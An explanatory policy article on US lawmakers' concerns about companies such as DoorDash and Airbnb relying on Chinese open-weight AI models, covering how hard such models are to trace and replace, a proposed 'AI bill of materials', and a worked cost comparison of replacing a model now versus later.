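DoorDash's evidence to the committees also suggests that replacing a model takes months at most. The company had deployed 25 Chinese model families, spending at least $5,000 on computing and serving costs for each. Bot Mutiny reports that DoorDash estimated it could take up to six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. These are untested estimates, and a company under investigation has a reason to make switching look easy. Still, six months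 is close to the seven that the Pentagon needed for Claude.

The chairs make a stronger case that these models are hard to trace. People can modify a downloaded model, rename it and build it into another product. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in Cursor, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. The models are also hard to trace through companies' financial accounts. Airbnb uses a version of Alibaba's Qwen to summarize about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, but IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer anything.

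Removing an AI system from the whole economy could therefore take much longer than removing it from one company. A bank may have to wait for its software supplier, which may be waiting for the maker of a tool it uses. If each of the three needs six months and can't start until the company it depends on has finished, the bank finishes after 18 months.

The chairs recommend an "AI bill of materials", which would make it easier to find the models inside a product. This would be useful even if Chinese models turned out to be harmless, because companies would need the same information to remove a faulty American model. The chairs also want to bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow waivers, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. As of October, the US had no blanket ban (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

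In August, before the report came out, a DoorDash spokesperson responded to the investigation by saying that the company supported American leadership in AI and wanted the benefits to reach the wider economy, not just the largest companies. 观察者网's *给特朗普送外卖的公司用中国AI，美议员忍不了* (2026), which carries that reply, adds that there was so far no evidence of widespread hidden "back doors" in Chinese models. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026) called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American businesses and consumers.

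Global Times is Chinese state media, so its choice of experts is hardly neutral, but the point about cost is reasonable. The chairs themselves accept that businesses choose these models for their price and performance, and that running them on US servers substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. But none of these replies covers how long removal would take. DoorDash's estimate is the most useful answer to that question.

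The fact that removing a model later would be slow or expensive does not necessarily mean a company should remove it now. Suppose replacing a model costs $1 million today and will cost $6 million in two years, once the company has built more around it. Replacing it today is cheaper on average than waiting only if the chance of having to remove it exceeds one in six. Any savings from using the cheap model in the meantime would raise that threshold.

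Collingridge advised keeping technologies easy to change. The company could spend $200,000 to keep its prompts tested on a second model, which would reduce the cost of a later replacement to $2 million. If p is the chance of having to remove the model, this plan costs $200,000 + p × $2 million on average. When p is between 5% and 40%, that is less than the cost of either replacing the model today or waiting without preparation.
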